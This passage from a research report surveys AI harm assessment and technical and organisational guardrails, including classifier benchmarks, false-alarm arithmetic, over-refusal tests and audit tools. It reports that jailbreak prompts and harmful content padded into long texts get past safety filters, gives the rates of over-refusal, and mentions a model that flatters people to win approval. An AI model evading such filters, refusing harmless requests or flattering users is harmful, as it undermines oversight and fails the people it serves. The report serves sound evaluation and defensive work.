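| Individuals | A system fires a worker by mistake | Bugs and oversights in development | Often hard to discover until someone is hurt |
| A group | A hiring system learns to discriminate against women | Biased data | Inspectors can spot it early, but repair requires better data |
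| Society | A recommendation system radicalises part of the population | Systems that work correctly, used at scale or misused | The early harms look too small to matter |

In the white paper, harm to a group means that people were harmed because of something they share, such as sex, race, age or disability, regardless of how many were harmed. More than 50 people fell ill when a warehouse robot punctured a can of bear spray, but the paper classes this as harm to individuals because the victims were not harmed for who they were.

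The classes can overlap. In one of the white paper's examples, a social media feed keeps a young person scrolling, and she becomes depressed because everyone she sees looks happier than she is. Her injury is individual, but Einarsson and colleagues count the problem, which they call "death by a thousand cuts", as harm to society because the feed reaches so many people like her.

Word completion fits best in the class of harm to society, because the software works exactly as its makers intended and any loss to one user is slight. Given the usual cause listed in the table for this class, a search for bugs or biased data could find nothing wrong.

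### How scale changes the sum

The third step, quantifying harm, combines how badly a system hurts each person with how widely people use it. The participants agreed that scale counted as much as the direct effect on each victim. For example, a hypothetical system that causes one incident per million uses would cause about one a day if people used it a million times a day. At 500 million uses a day, it would cause about 500, although it had become no less reliable. If the developer halved the incident rate during that growth, there would still be about 250 a day.

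A test that measures only an error rate misses the total harm, which also depends on how widely a system is used. Einarsson and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars. If companies put more of them on the road and the accident rate stays the same, the total harm rises. To keep it steady, the companies would have to cut the accident rate as fast as the fleet grows.

Adding up harm is easy when every incident is alike. Comparing different kinds of harm, as the white paper proposes, is much harder. Few would disagree with its claim that a system that might kill people is worse than one that might fire them by mistake. But it also calls the harm from a feed fairly insignificant when one user starts to worry about her body, and catastrophic when the feed has millions of users. To compare that harm with a fatal car crash, somebody must decide how many cases of mild distress are as bad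 as one death. Some philosophers think that no number is enough. The white paper leaves the method of comparison to the wider AI safety community.

Multiplying also assumes that each use adds a separate harm, which is wrong for Hammond's example. If only one person in a city accepted every suggestion, public conversation would be unaffected. The sameness he worries about appears only when a large share of people rely on similar software, so it could grow faster than the number of users. Counting individual incidents would miss this harm, because no single message would qualify as one.

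The calculation also leaves out benefits. A completion tool used 500 million times a day saves a great deal of typing, and it may make texting possible for someone with a tremor. Three of the white paper's four meanings of "safe" require a comparison with either the system's benefits or what the system replaced, but the paper's measure of harm includes neither.

### Records of past incidents

CASMI relies heavily on the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures. It is the best place to begin because most of the harms in it have actually happened. The white paper gives the examples of navigation apps that sent drivers towards wildfires and a grading system that gave students the wrong marks. Before building a grading system, a developer can look up what went wrong with earlier ones.

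But people report incidents voluntarily, often after a newspaper has covered them. A strange robot accident makes the news, but a clerk may never learn that software ranked her last for promotion. The database also doesn't record how often people use each system. Suppose it held 40 reports about one chatbot and 10 about another. The first would look four times as dangerous, but if it had a hundred times as many users, its rate of reported incidents per user would be 25 times lower. Researchers at MIT run an incident tracker that sorts the database's reports by type of risk and severity. Sorting makes patterns easier to find, but it doesn't add the incidents that nobody reported or the number of uses that went well.

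The records are therefore good evidence that a kind of harm can occur, but not of how common it is. They are least reliable for slow harms, such as a phone's text suggestions gradually changing how someone writes, because people don't report them.

### Stories about the future

CASMI funded a project that looks for harms that haven't happened yet by asking ordinary people to write short stories about how AI could affect their lives. In Northwestern University's *How Scenario Writing Could Help Us Build a Safer AI Future* (2023), Kimon Kieslich, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, called it "basically a qualitative data gathering approach". The team was testing and refining the method so that other researchers could use it, and ultimately aimed to prevent harm and inform regulation.

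Lay people are worth asking because they know things about their own lives that experts don't. A home carer who drives between clients all day may see at once what a scheduling algorithm would do to her lunch break. The project's full title calls the method "diversity-sensitive", and recruiting varied writers makes sense because a panel of software engineers would probably think mostly of problems they face themselves.

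A story can show that a harm is conceivable but not that it is likely, and vivid stories may crowd out dull but probable ones. People also draw on what they have read or watched, so fifty stories about killer robots may reflect films rather than likely harms. It would help to record the scenarios and count how many have come true after a few years.

### Practitioners in a room

In June 2024 CASMI held a workshop with the Rockefeller Foundation for technologists and practitioners from medicine, journalism and law. CASMI's report, *AI Safety*, describes three exercises. Participants listed the benefits and harms of AI in their field, grouped them and ranked them by impact. They wrote scenarios set in the near future. They also discussed how their professions track things that go wrong.

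The scenarios show what practitioners add. In one, a clinic photographs a dark spot on the skin of a busy man, Bill Howard. A model classifies it as a harmless mole, and an exhausted doctor agrees. Neither man knows that the model was trained only on images from a different kind of machine and labels all of this clinic's images "benign". Months later a dermatologist recognises skin cancer. The story combines a fault in the data, which an engineer might have thought of, with the doctor's lack of time to check, which someone who has worked in a crowded clinic would know about.

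Another scenario is closer to Hammond's worry. James, a medical student with an interest in psychiatry, uses a learning platform that recommends courses he is likely to enjoy. Because he is athletic, it keeps suggesting courses on bones and muscles, and he becomes an orthopaedic surgeon. He is content, and the platform does raise students' satisfaction with the speciality they choose. The harm, which no complaint from James would reveal, is that psychiatry ends up with fewer men and orthopaedics with more athletes.

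The lists of harms are less impressive. The medical list has four separate entries on bias and several more on doctors' over-reliance on AI, alongside items as broad as "impact on environment". Most entries give an imagined example but no estimate of how often the harm occurs. CASMI said the scenarios were meant as a "proof of concept", not as complete coverage. The choice of participants is also a problem. Doctors, lawyers and journalists are well placed to see how AI may erode their skills or replace them, and both concerns appear in the lists, but patients, defendants and readers might have ranked the harms differently.

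The discussion of record-keeping may be the most useful part. Hospitals already have incident-reporting systems, lawyers have complaints procedures for misconduct, and newsrooms check facts. CASMI proposed to approach the professional organisations and use these channels to add reports to the AI Incident Database. The database would then rely less on press coverage, because a nurse could report a faulty recommendation through a form she already uses. The reports would not show how often a system was used, though a hospital, unlike a newspaper, could probably work that out.

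CASMI also wanted to include invented scenarios in the database, which is riskier. A developer could learn from Bill Howard's story, but a researcher counting cases of missed cancer must be able to exclude it, so invented cases would need clear labels or a separate collection.

### Looking for hazards in the design

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson developed, lets safety engineers search for possible harms without relying on past victims or someone skilled at imagining scenarios. It treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every part works properly, if the parts interact in an unsafe way.

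STPA has four stages. The analysts first name the losses they want to avoid, such as death or injury, and the hazards, which are system states that could lead to those losses. They then draw a diagram showing who or what controls what, including the commands that pass down and the information that comes back. For each command, they ask whether it could be unsafe for the controller to withhold it, to give it, to give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. Finally, they work out how each unsafe command could come about and change the design to prevent it.

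The same stages can be applied to word completion. The loss might be that a user no longer expresses her own views, and the hazard that she accepts suggested replies without considering them. The software controls what appears on the screen and receives her taps as feedback, while she controls what she sends. Showing a suggestion could be unsafe if it appears too early, before she has thought of an answer, or if it appears at all in some situations, such as when a friend has written about a death. Suggestions could also go on too long, for example if she has accepted the last twenty without a pause.

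Each of these suggests a design change. The phone could wait until she has typed a few words, offer nothing in some conversations, or stop for a while after several taps in a row. CASMI's roadmap calls deliberate obstacles like these "friction" and lists their effectiveness as an open question. It also notes that a system that criticises a user's own answer may have quite different effects from one that supplies the answer, even if both use the same model. The phone could let her write first and then offer improvements.

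STPA suits the harms that Einarsson and colleagues find hardest to catch, which come from systems that function correctly. It also fits their advice to learn from older safety fields. Teams can start using it while the product is still being designed, when changes are easy to make.

STPA also has limits. Analysts must name the losses at the outset, so they can't use it to decide whether sounding like everybody else is a loss. It gives no probabilities, so a team may end up with a long list of unsafe commands and little idea which to fix first. A diagram of one user and one phone also leaves out what happens when half a country uses the same software, although analysts could draw a larger one. A centre would do well to combine the methods, asking practitioners and lay people to suggest losses, using STPA to trace how a design could produce them, and checking incident records to see whether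 it has.

### How much does "safety" cover?

CASMI treats nearly all harm from AI as a safety issue. Its roadmap covers injury, discrimination, job losses and the disruption of whole industries. This is close to the Safety Conception, the view that a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm of any kind from AI. Others reserve the term "AI safety" for catastrophes that very capable systems might cause, or for the kind of accident that safety engineers have always dealt with.

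A narrower meaning of "safety" has practical advantages. Preventing an AI agent from breaking into a power station and preventing a hiring tool from rejecting older applicants require different skills, and a field that tries to cover every harm may not become good at preventing any of them. A broad label can also mislead, since a company might advertise its spending on "safety" when most of the money goes on keeping its chatbot polite. And if safety means the absence of every harm, hardly any useful product is safe, because even a good one may put somebody out of work.

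The argument for the broad definition is that narrower ones are hard to defend. A definition limited to serious harms could exclude a mild harm to hundreds of millions of people, which may be worse in total than a grave accident. Drawing the line by technology doesn't work well either, because the same flaw can have minor or grave consequences. A model that has learned to win people's approval may merely flatter a poet, or it may encourage a person in crisis to do something irreversible. A definition that covers only one of these cases would separate researchers who are working on the same flaw.

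The broad meaning of harm seems better for setting priorities, provided that nobody treats all harms as equally urgent. It lets a funder compare a project on rogue agents with one on depressed teenagers by how much harm each could prevent. A narrow definition might exclude the project on teenagers before anyone made the comparison. Researchers can still specialise, as they do in medicine, which includes dermatology even though heart attacks kill more people.

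But the Safety Conception takes the idea of harm for granted. Anyone who accepts this conception must still decide whether the man who taps "So sorry for your loss" has suffered a setback, or his sister has, or neither. CASMI's August 2022 roadmap included the open question "What kinds of impacts count as harms and how do we measure them?"

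## How do technical guardrails work, and how are their errors counted?

University groups have worked on four main kinds of technical guardrail. Classifiers label users' messages and the model's answers. Detectors of unfamiliar inputs send anything unlike the training data to a person. Rule checkers inspect an agent's actions before they run, and audit software tests a model before its release.

### How to build a classifier

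A safety classifier needs a written policy, a large set of examples labelled under that policy, and a model to train on them. WildGuard is a useful example because the researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, the University of Washington and Seoul National University who built it released both the model and its training data.

In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) began with 13 kinds of harm in four groups: privacy, misinformation, harmful language and malicious uses. They then assembled 86,759 training examples, some of which are single messages to a chatbot and others messages paired with the chatbot's answer. Language models wrote most of the examples, and only 1,888, about 2%, are messages from real conversations. A version of the guardrail trained without these real messages scored about 10 points lower, out of 100, on a separate test of real conversations.

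GPT-4, then a leading commercial model, checked the labels on the synthetic answers. To test its labels, the team also had people label 500 items. The labellers agreed with GPT-4 on 92% of the labels for harmful messages but only 82% of those for harmful answers.

The team then trained Mistral-7B, a small open language model, to read a message and an answer and label whether the message is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. The refusal label is needed because a harmless answer can still be a bad one. For example, a programmer might ask how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. If the chatbot replies that it can't help with violence, the reply is harmless but doesn't answer the question.

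In use, if WildGuard flags either the message or the draft answer, the software replaces the answer with a polite refusal.

WildGuard learned its policy during training, so an operator who wants a different policy would have to retrain it. Some newer classifiers take the policy as an input. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one called BabelGuard-7B, built at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, the University of Chicago and Fudan University. The operator supplies a rule along with the text, and the model classifies the text as breaking the rule or not and gives a short reason. A clinic could try out a rule against recommending doses without retraining the model, but it would still need to test how reliably the model applied the rule.

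### Counting the errors

Three rates describe the errors that a classifier makes on a labelled benchmark:

- Missed-case rate = missed cases ÷ all harmful items
- False-alarm rate = false alarms ÷ all harmless items
- Precision = correct flags ÷ all flags

Many papers report recall, the share of harmful items that the filter catches, which is 100% minus the missed-case rate. They often combine recall and precision in a single score called F1:

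F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. A filter that flags everything has perfect recall, but many of its flags are wrong, which lowers its F1.

Rao and colleagues tested WildGuard on 1,725 pairs of messages and answers, each labelled by three people. Its F1 score, out of 100, was 88.9 for harmful messages, 75.4 for harmful answers and 88.6 for refusals. GPT-4 scored 87.9, 77.3 and 92.4 on the same items, so WildGuard, a small free model, came close to a much larger commercial one. OpenAI's moderation tool scored only 12.1 on harmful messages, but it follows a different policy from the one used to build the test, which lowers its score.

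The labels in such tests are uncertain too. The three people's agreement on harmful answers was 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that an English benchmark often labels harmless content as harmful. When a filter correctly lets such an item through, the benchmark counts it as a missed case.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Most of a filter's flags can be wrong even when its error rates are low. In a hypothetical set of 1,000,000 chatbot conversations, 1,000 involve a person in crisis. A filter that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would raise 950 correct flags and 9,990 false ones.

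| | Crisis | No crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 989,010 | 989,060 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The filter flags 950 of the 1,000 people in crisis, misses the other 50, and raises 9,990 false alarms. Its precision is 950 ÷ 10,940, or 8.7%, so more than nine in ten flags are wrong. Crises are so rare that wrongly flagging just 1% of the 999,000 people who are not in crisis produces far more false alarms than correct flags. For half the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.1%.

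A typical benchmark would not reveal this problem. If researchers tested the same filter on 1,000 crisis conversations and 1,000 ordinary ones, it would catch 950 of the crises and raise 10 false alarms, for an F1 of about 97. On the million conversations, its F1 is about 16. To interpret a benchmark score, an operator therefore needs to know how common the harm is in both the test and real use.

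Whether 9,990 false alarms are acceptable depends on what a flag triggers. If it displays a helpline number, most people who don't need the number lose very little by seeing it. If staff spend two minutes reading each flagged conversation, the work takes about 365 hours, and strangers read nearly 10,000 private conversations for no good reason. Sending the police to each address would be indefensible. Many classifiers produce a score, and the operator chooses how high it must be to trigger a flag. The operator can set a low threshold for showing the helpline number and a much higher one for anything intrusive.

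### Two filters may be little better than one

Defence in depth works best when the filters make different mistakes. Suppose each of two filters misses 10% of crisis conversations. If their errors are independent, the second filter misses 10% of the cases that the first one missed, so together they miss 1%, or 10 of the 1,000 people in crisis in the example above. But if both filters miss the same people, the second catches no one whom the first missed, and the pair still misses 10%, or 100 people.

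WildGuard's results suggest that the errors of different safeguards can be far from independent. Rao and colleagues sent 2,000 harmful messages, written to get past safeguards, to two versions of a chatbot called Tulu 2. The basic version complied with 79.8% of them. Adding WildGuard cut this to 2.4%, so WildGuard let through about 3% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The other version had extra safety training and, without WildGuard, complied with only 2.3%, or about 46 messages. With WildGuard added, about 14 of those 46 attacks (30%) still succeeded, compared with the one or two expected if WildGuard had again let through 3%.

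The messages that defeated the chatbot's safety training also seem to have been unusually hard for the filter to catch. One likely reason is that both were trained on data that included attacks researchers had generated with the same framework. But fourteen messages is a small sample, and GPT-4 classified the answers as compliant or not, so a few of the fourteen may be classification errors.

Adding a filter can also add false alarms. If the operator acts whenever either filter flags a conversation, and each wrongly flags 1% of ordinary conversations, together they will wrongly flag between 1% and 2%. In the crisis example, that could mean up to 19,980 false alarms instead of 9,990.

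### Over-refusal

When an operator blocks whatever the filter flags, a false alarm makes the system refuse a harmless request, which is called over-refusal. A model's training can also cause it to over-refuse, even without a filter.

When a guardrail wrongly refuses a request, the user bears the consequences. Suppose a nurse asks what dose of paracetamol damages the liver because she is worried about a patient who has taken too many tablets. A refusal delays her when she has little time, and she has to guess which word triggered it. People who write about abuse, illness or suicide, whether from experience or for their work, probably face this more often because they need words that trigger filters.

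The best-known test of over-refusal is XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The prompts use figurative language, ask about historical events or contain words with two meanings, such as "kill" in the Python example. Researchers score a filter by the share of these prompts it wrongly flags. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) still uses XSTest. But developers know the test well. WildGuard's training data, for instance, included harmless prompts modelled on XSTest's categories, so a good XSTest score is weaker evidence of how WildGuard would treat other kinds of harmless prompt.

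WildGuard's developers also extended XSTest with answers from chatbots. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports that the newer filter it describes missed 6.4% of the harmful answers in the extended test and wrongly flagged 5.4% of the safe ones. Because 82.5% of the answers were safe, those rates amounted to about 5 missed cases and 20 false alarms.

A filter can block more harmless messages and still let more attacks through. Besides the 2,000 attacks, Rao and colleagues sent 250 harmless messages written in the style of attacks to Tulu 2. With WildGuard, the basic chatbot refused one of them (0.4%). With a filter called Aegis-Guard Defensive, it refused 40 (16%), but it also complied with 12.4% of the real attacks, about five times as many as with WildGuard.

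Two filters can also have nearly the same F1 but flag harmless content at quite different rates. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a computer chip, compares a filter built by the chip's makers with several public ones. On messages and answers in English and five other languages, the makers' larger filter scored within one F1 point of Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B, the strongest of the public filters. But it flagged 9.8% of the harmless items, less than half of Qwen3Guard's rate. The three public filters with published rates in this comparison, including Qwen3Guard, flagged between 17.8% and 29.2%.

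The developer reported these results for its own product. The F1 scores are also somewhat inflated for any filter with a "controversial" label between safe and unsafe. On each benchmark, the developer counted "controversial" as safe or as unsafe, whichever gave the better score, but an operator has to choose before knowing the right answers.

False-alarm rates in ordinary use are probably much lower than these, because researchers fill tests of over-refusal with the harmless items that filters are most likely to flag. If even the lowest rate, 9.8%, held across the 999,000 conversations without a crisis, the filter would raise nearly 98,000 false alarms, which would be unworkable. The tests are good for comparing filters, but operators can't use them to predict how many customers a filter will wrongly flag.

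*TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guardrail models on users' prompts, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and the final answers. Some let through too much harmful content, others blocked too much safe content, and only a few balanced the two errors reasonably well. Determined users can get past even the stronger filters.

### Other languages

Developers train many filters mainly on English text or on translations from English. *HaloGuard 2.0* reports that Llama Guard 3, a Meta filter, has an F1 score of 79.4 for English messages and 68.0 for messages in 17 languages. For answers, the scores are 70.5 and 65.7. The English and multilingual scores come from different benchmarks, so language may not explain the whole difference.

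False alarms can depend on language too. A multilingual filter can give text in a non-Latin script a higher "unsafe" score because of the script alone, which *HaloGuard 1.0* calls a script-to-label shortcut. A filter with this fault could block a recipe question in Arabic but allow the same question in English.

Translation also loses local expressions and leaves out local law. Zhao and colleagues therefore built their benchmark, BabelSafe, from 17 laws, draft laws and official guidelines, each in its original language. They extracted rules and generated requests that break or respect each one. The harmless requests mention the same dangerous subjects as the harmful ones, so a filter that reacts only to words will do badly. In a harder set, the harmful purpose is less obvious. The test has about 20,000 items in 13 language settings, including Turkish and Canadian French. Five language models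 labelled each item, and the team kept it only if at least four agreed. People who checked a sample agreed with the labels 81.6% of the time.

The table gives results for BabelGuard-7B and four filters from companies. The last two columns come from *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026), a separate study of long texts.

| Filter | Average F1, six older multilingual benchmarks | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Harder harmful requests caught | Caught in texts of 256 words | Caught in texts of 32,768 words |
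|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabelGuard-7B | 82 | 99% | 6% | 97% | — | — |
| Nemotron Safety Guard v3 | 76 | 59% | 16% | 14% | 78% | 17% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 71 | 94% | 27% | 72% | 84% | 69% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 69 | 44% | 6% | 4% | 88% | 33% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 55 | 30% | 4% | 16% | 56% | 7% |

Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard seldom flag harmless requests in BabelSafe, mainly because they flag few requests of any kind. Llama Guard 3 1B, an older and smaller filter that isn't in the table, flagged 46% of the harmful requests and 46% of the harmless ones, which is about as accurate as flagging requests at random.

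BabelGuard-7B did best, but the comparison favours it. Its developers trained it on other items from the same benchmark, and they gave the relevant rule only to it and to gpt-oss-safeguard. The other filters had to rely on their own general policies without seeing the rule. On the six older benchmarks, BabelGuard-7B led the best rival by only five points. It also wrongly flagged 19% of the harmless requests in the harder set, while gpt-oss-safeguard flagged almost none.

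BabelSafe's 13 settings include no Indian or African languages, so a hospital in Chennai that wants a Tamil filter would learn little from it.

### Long conversations

Developers train and test filters almost entirely on short texts, but people can talk to a chatbot for hours. Chen and colleagues took items from 17 existing benchmarks, placed each one inside harmless text from Wikipedia, and varied the total length from 256 to 32,768 words. They tested 15 filters, counting some models twice because they have both a strict and a loose setting. The table above uses Qwen3Guard's strict setting.

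On average, the share of harmful texts that the filters caught was 50 percentage points lower for the longest texts than for the shortest. WildGuard caught 86% at 256 words, 14% at about 4,000 words and 0.09% at the longest length. Part of this drop was a malfunction, because about 40% of WildGuard's outputs at the longest length were unreadable and the researchers counted those as errors.

The decline comes partly from the text's length, but mostly from the harmful passage making up a smaller part of it. The average share caught fell from 85% to 68% when the team filled the whole text with copies of the harmful item, and from 76% to 25% when they used harmless filler. In six of the filters, the researchers measured attention, the weights that set how much each part of a text affects the decision. As the filler grew, the weight on the harmful passage fell to between a third and a fifth of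 its original value.

The filters also missed more harmful texts as length increased when the filler came from real conversations with chatbots. Six filters caught an average of 69% of harmful texts at 256 words, 44% at about 2,000 and 27% at the longest length. Someone could easily write and read 2,000 words in an evening with a chatbot.

Guardrails may perform better in a real crisis than these numbers suggest. The researchers surrounded each harmful passage with harmless text, some of it on a similar subject, but a person in distress is likely to express that distress more than once. An operator who checks each message separately, as it arrives, would also avoid much of the problem.

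A similar remedy is to cut a long text into pieces of between 64 and 512 words, run the filter on each piece, and flag the whole text if the filter flags any piece. Chen and colleagues matched the size of the pieces to the length of the text, and left some texts whole. Across five tests, this improved the scores of six filters by an average of 22 points, though it took more computing.

Checking many pieces gives the filter many chances to be wrong. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces, and the errors are independent, a harmless text of 64 pieces has a 47% chance of a false alarm (1 − 0.99⁶⁴). To guard against this, Chen and colleagues used F1, a score that drops when there are more false alarms, to choose the settings and to evaluate three of the five tests. But harmful texts make up a far larger share of their tests than of what a real chatbot would see, so an operator could still get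 too many false alarms.

A filter that checks one message at a time can also miss a pattern. A man's messages, for example, may grow a little more hopeless each day without any one of them being alarming. Some newer filters therefore keep a running score for the whole conversation. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) shows how sensitive such a filter can be to its threshold. With a threshold chosen on one data set, the filter flagged all 120 harmless conversations in a sample from another, but with a threshold chosen on different data, it flagged none of about 1,000. A second version wrongly flagged 11.6% or 20%, depending on which data its developers had used to set the threshold. An operator who copies a threshold from a paper therefore takes a considerable risk, and would do better to set it using conversations from the service itself.

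### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A model may perform well on the kind of text it learned from and badly on anything else, often without any sign of doubt. One remedy is to detect unfamiliar inputs and pass them to a person. Yixuan Li, whose work on the risks of adapting large models CASMI funded, studied this at the University of Wisconsin–Madison with two colleagues. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, used the following method:

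1. A language model turns each familiar text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together.
2. When a new text arrives, the software measures its distance from the familiar ones.
3. The developers set a limit on this distance so that 95% of familiar texts fall within it.
4. If the new text lies beyond the limit, the main model makes no prediction and an expert can take over.

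The team used RoBERTa, a widely used language model, to detect unfamiliar texts, and tested whether it needed fine-tuning, which means further training on the task. They used posts from 20 online discussion groups as the familiar texts and tested the detector on seven other collections, including film reviews and picture captions. Without fine-tuning, the detector let through less than 2% of the film reviews and none of the texts in the other six collections. With the best kind of fine-tuning, it let through 24.8% of the texts in one of those six.

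The paper's title calls such models "near perfect", but this applies only when the new texts come from a different source. The team also split one collection of news stories by subject, treating some subjects as familiar and the rest as unfamiliar. Without fine-tuning, the model let through between 85% and 94% of the unfamiliar stories, depending on how it measured distance. It let through 95% of the familiar stories by design, so it could barely tell the two apart. Fine-tuning reduced the share of unfamiliar stories let through to nearly half.

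Suppose a hospital trains a model to sort patients' messages into appointments, prescriptions and billing. This method would probably flag a message about football, which would do little damage if missed. It would be much less likely to flag a message about a dangerous side effect that never came up in training, because that message looks like the others.

The hospital also has to decide how long to fine-tune its model. Without fine-tuning, RoBERTa assigned only about 5% of the discussion posts to the right group, no better than guessing. After one round of training it got about 80% right, but further rounds made it worse at spotting texts from other sources. Uppaal and colleagues suggest stopping early as a compromise.

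The method also has a built-in false-alarm rate of 5%, the share of familiar texts that fall outside the limit. A service that handles a million routine messages would send 50,000 of them to a person. The study involved no people, so it can't show whether an expert would have time to review the messages or would make better decisions than the model.

### Checking an agent's actions

Imagine that a clinic gives an agent tools for reading its calendar, cancelling appointments and sending messages. A check on each action might work like this:

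1. The clinic writes a rule about a tool, for example that the agent may cancel an appointment only for the patient who is logged in.
2. When the agent requests a cancellation, the software holds the request and reads the name of the tool and the details of the appointment.
3. It compares those details with the clinic's own records, without relying on the agent's account of them.
4. It then allows the action, refuses it or asks a member of staff, and keeps a record of the decision.

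Unlike a classifier, this kind of check can be exact, as Amer and colleagues proved for bans on named actions. But it is hard to write rules that match what the clinic cares about. If a patient writes "I can't wait to see Dr Shah" and the agent misreads this as a request to cancel, the rule allows the cancellation because she is logged in and the appointment is hers. The same rule would stop a woman from cancelling for her elderly mother, which the family would consider a false alarm.

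Some rules also depend on the meaning of a text. To enforce a rule against revealing a diagnosis to anyone but the patient, the software has to recognise a diagnosis in a message. That requires a classifier, which will miss some cases and raise some false alarms. These errors add up over the actions in a task, as they do over the pieces of a long text. If a task takes 20 actions and the check wrongly stops 1% of them, about 18% of tasks will be interrupted needlessly at least once.

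### Auditing a model before release

An audit can find problems before anyone uses a system, whereas the guardrails above work during use. Julia Stoyanovich's group at New York University built an audit tool called Virny with funding from CASMI and others, and CASMI's *Outcomes* lists it among the centre's results. Virny suits models that use records to predict things about people, such as whether someone will repay a loan, and was not designed for chatbots.

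*Responsible Model Selection with Virny and VirnyView* (Herasymuk, Khan and Stoyanovich, 2024) describes how Virny works. The user supplies a data set, several candidate models and the groups to compare, such as men and women. Virny first calculates accuracy, missed cases and false alarms for everybody and for each group. It then measures stability by training many versions of each model on slightly different samples of the data and comparing their predictions. Finally, it calculates how much the groups differ on each measure.

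Stability matters because an accurate model can still make arbitrary decisions. *An Epistemic and Aleatoric Decomposition of Arbitrariness* (2023) explains that adding or removing a few training examples can produce a different model, which may reverse the prediction for a particular person. Two versions of a lending model might both be right 85% of the time and still disagree about the same applicant, so whether she gets the loan would depend on which records happened to be in the training sample. If this happens more often to one group than another, comparing their average accuracy may not reveal it.

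In their worked example, the developers used census data to predict whether people in the state of Georgia earned at least $50,000 a year. They started with 12 models, combining four model types with three strengths of a correction for unfairness. They then set limits on accuracy, stability, and the gaps between groups in missed cases and in stability. Only 4 of the 12 models met all four limits.

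None of those four was clearly best. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, had the best overall results, but its missed-case rate differed by 8.6 percentage points between racial groups and by 4.3 between the sexes. A missed case is a person who earns $50,000 or more but whom the model classifies as earning less. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, had much smaller gaps but was slightly less stable. Herasymuk and colleagues say the choice depends on how people will use the model.

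This fits CASMI's separation of facts from judgement. Virny can measure a gap, but someone who understands lending or public benefits must decide how large a gap is tolerable. The group has since begun helping developers build models as well as check them. *VirnyFlow* (Herasymuk, Protsiv and Stoyanovich, 2025) sets out a design space for the whole process.

The user sets the limits in Virny, and the software cannot stop a release. If none of the 12 models had passed, the developers could have loosened the limits and run the audit again.

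## What organisational guardrails do the centres offer, and are they used?

Managers and regulators can stop an organisation from releasing a bad system, which audit software can't do. University groups have made several products to help people with such decisions, including questions for a public agency to answer before it builds anything, cards for people affected by an algorithm, and a tool that lets people without technical training audit a system. Nearly all the published evidence on these products comes from the researchers who designed them. It suggests that participants found the products useful, but not that any agency or company has dropped or corrected a system because of one.

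### Questions to ask before building anything

Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to detect fraud. After more than two years, the agency found that MiDAS had wrongly flagged over 90% of its cases, and stopped using it. In *The Situate AI Guidebook*, Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024) argue that many such failures begin when an agency first decides what problem to solve. Most toolkits come too late to help, because they are designed for use after someone has decided to build the system.

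The guidebook, which CASMI lists among its outcomes, is for public agency staff who must decide whether to go ahead with an AI system. It contains 132 questions on four topics.

| Topic | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goals and intended use | 52 | If the tool did its job perfectly, what problems might that create elsewhere? |
| Society and law | 38 | Can the people affected take legal action? |
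| Data and modelling | 18 | Has the meaning of the data changed over time? |
| Governance | 24 | Who will really monitor the tool, and how does that team compare with the ideal one? |

Suppose a county wants software to predict which tenants will fall behind with their rent. A facilitator chooses a topic and invites the people needed to discuss it. Lawyers and the staff who deal with tenants are needed for questions about society and law, while developers can handle the data questions alone. No meeting could cover all 52 questions on goals, so the guidebook recommends 19 and lets participants substitute others. The facilitator notes disagreements and any questions that nobody can answer yet.

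Afterwards, the facilitator writes a report with a recommendation, the reasons for it, the main arguments against it and the remaining tasks. The county publishes the report, holds public meetings, accepts anonymous comments online and says how it will respond.

A developer at one agency described a project that these questions might have stopped. The agency's leaders had asked for a model to find fraud "where there wasn't already suspicion of fraud". The developer realised that it would flag far more people than staff could investigate, which is a common problem when searching a large population for something rare. The first example in the table could have revealed this in an afternoon.

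But the guidebook can't make anyone act on the answers. The original design required participants to agree on a recommendation before moving on, but Kawakami and colleagues dropped this requirement after agency staff called it impractical. That was probably wise, since a group under pressure to agree may just agree with its most senior member. However, a director can now buy the software even after hearing and recording every objection. The main check on this is publishing the report, and Kawakami and colleagues say that the public stage still needs more research.

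Rank is also a problem in the meetings. One frontline worker wanted compulsory attendance because busy colleagues would otherwise skip the meetings, and those who came might not be typical. The same worker suggested that frontline staff first meet on their own and write down their concerns, because many social workers will argue for a client but not for themselves.

The design study involved 32 people: seven agency leaders, seven developers and analysts, seven frontline workers and 11 community advocates. The researchers approached 19 agencies. Five replied and four took part, so the participating agencies may be more interested in responsible AI than most. Participants suggested questions, and later participants also commented on the proposed process. They did not use the finished guidebook to make decisions about a real system.

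The guidebook's own criteria for success include easier communication between staff and earlier attention to ethics. None of them measures whether agencies reject more bad proposals or whether residents get a better service. An agency that considers many proposals could test the guidebook by using it for a random half of them and counting how many projects from each half it later had to abandon.

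The four agencies planned to try the guidebook in pilots, but no results seem to have appeared. In October 2025 the project's web page (Kawakami and colleagues, *Situate AI Guidebook*) still offered version 1, labelled "Work-In-Progress". Earlier that year the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025), an American non-profit, saw a "dearth of guidance" on how agencies should decide whether to use AI at all. Either the guidebook had not reached the people who needed it, or CDT did not regard a research prototype as guidance.

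### Cards for people an algorithm affects

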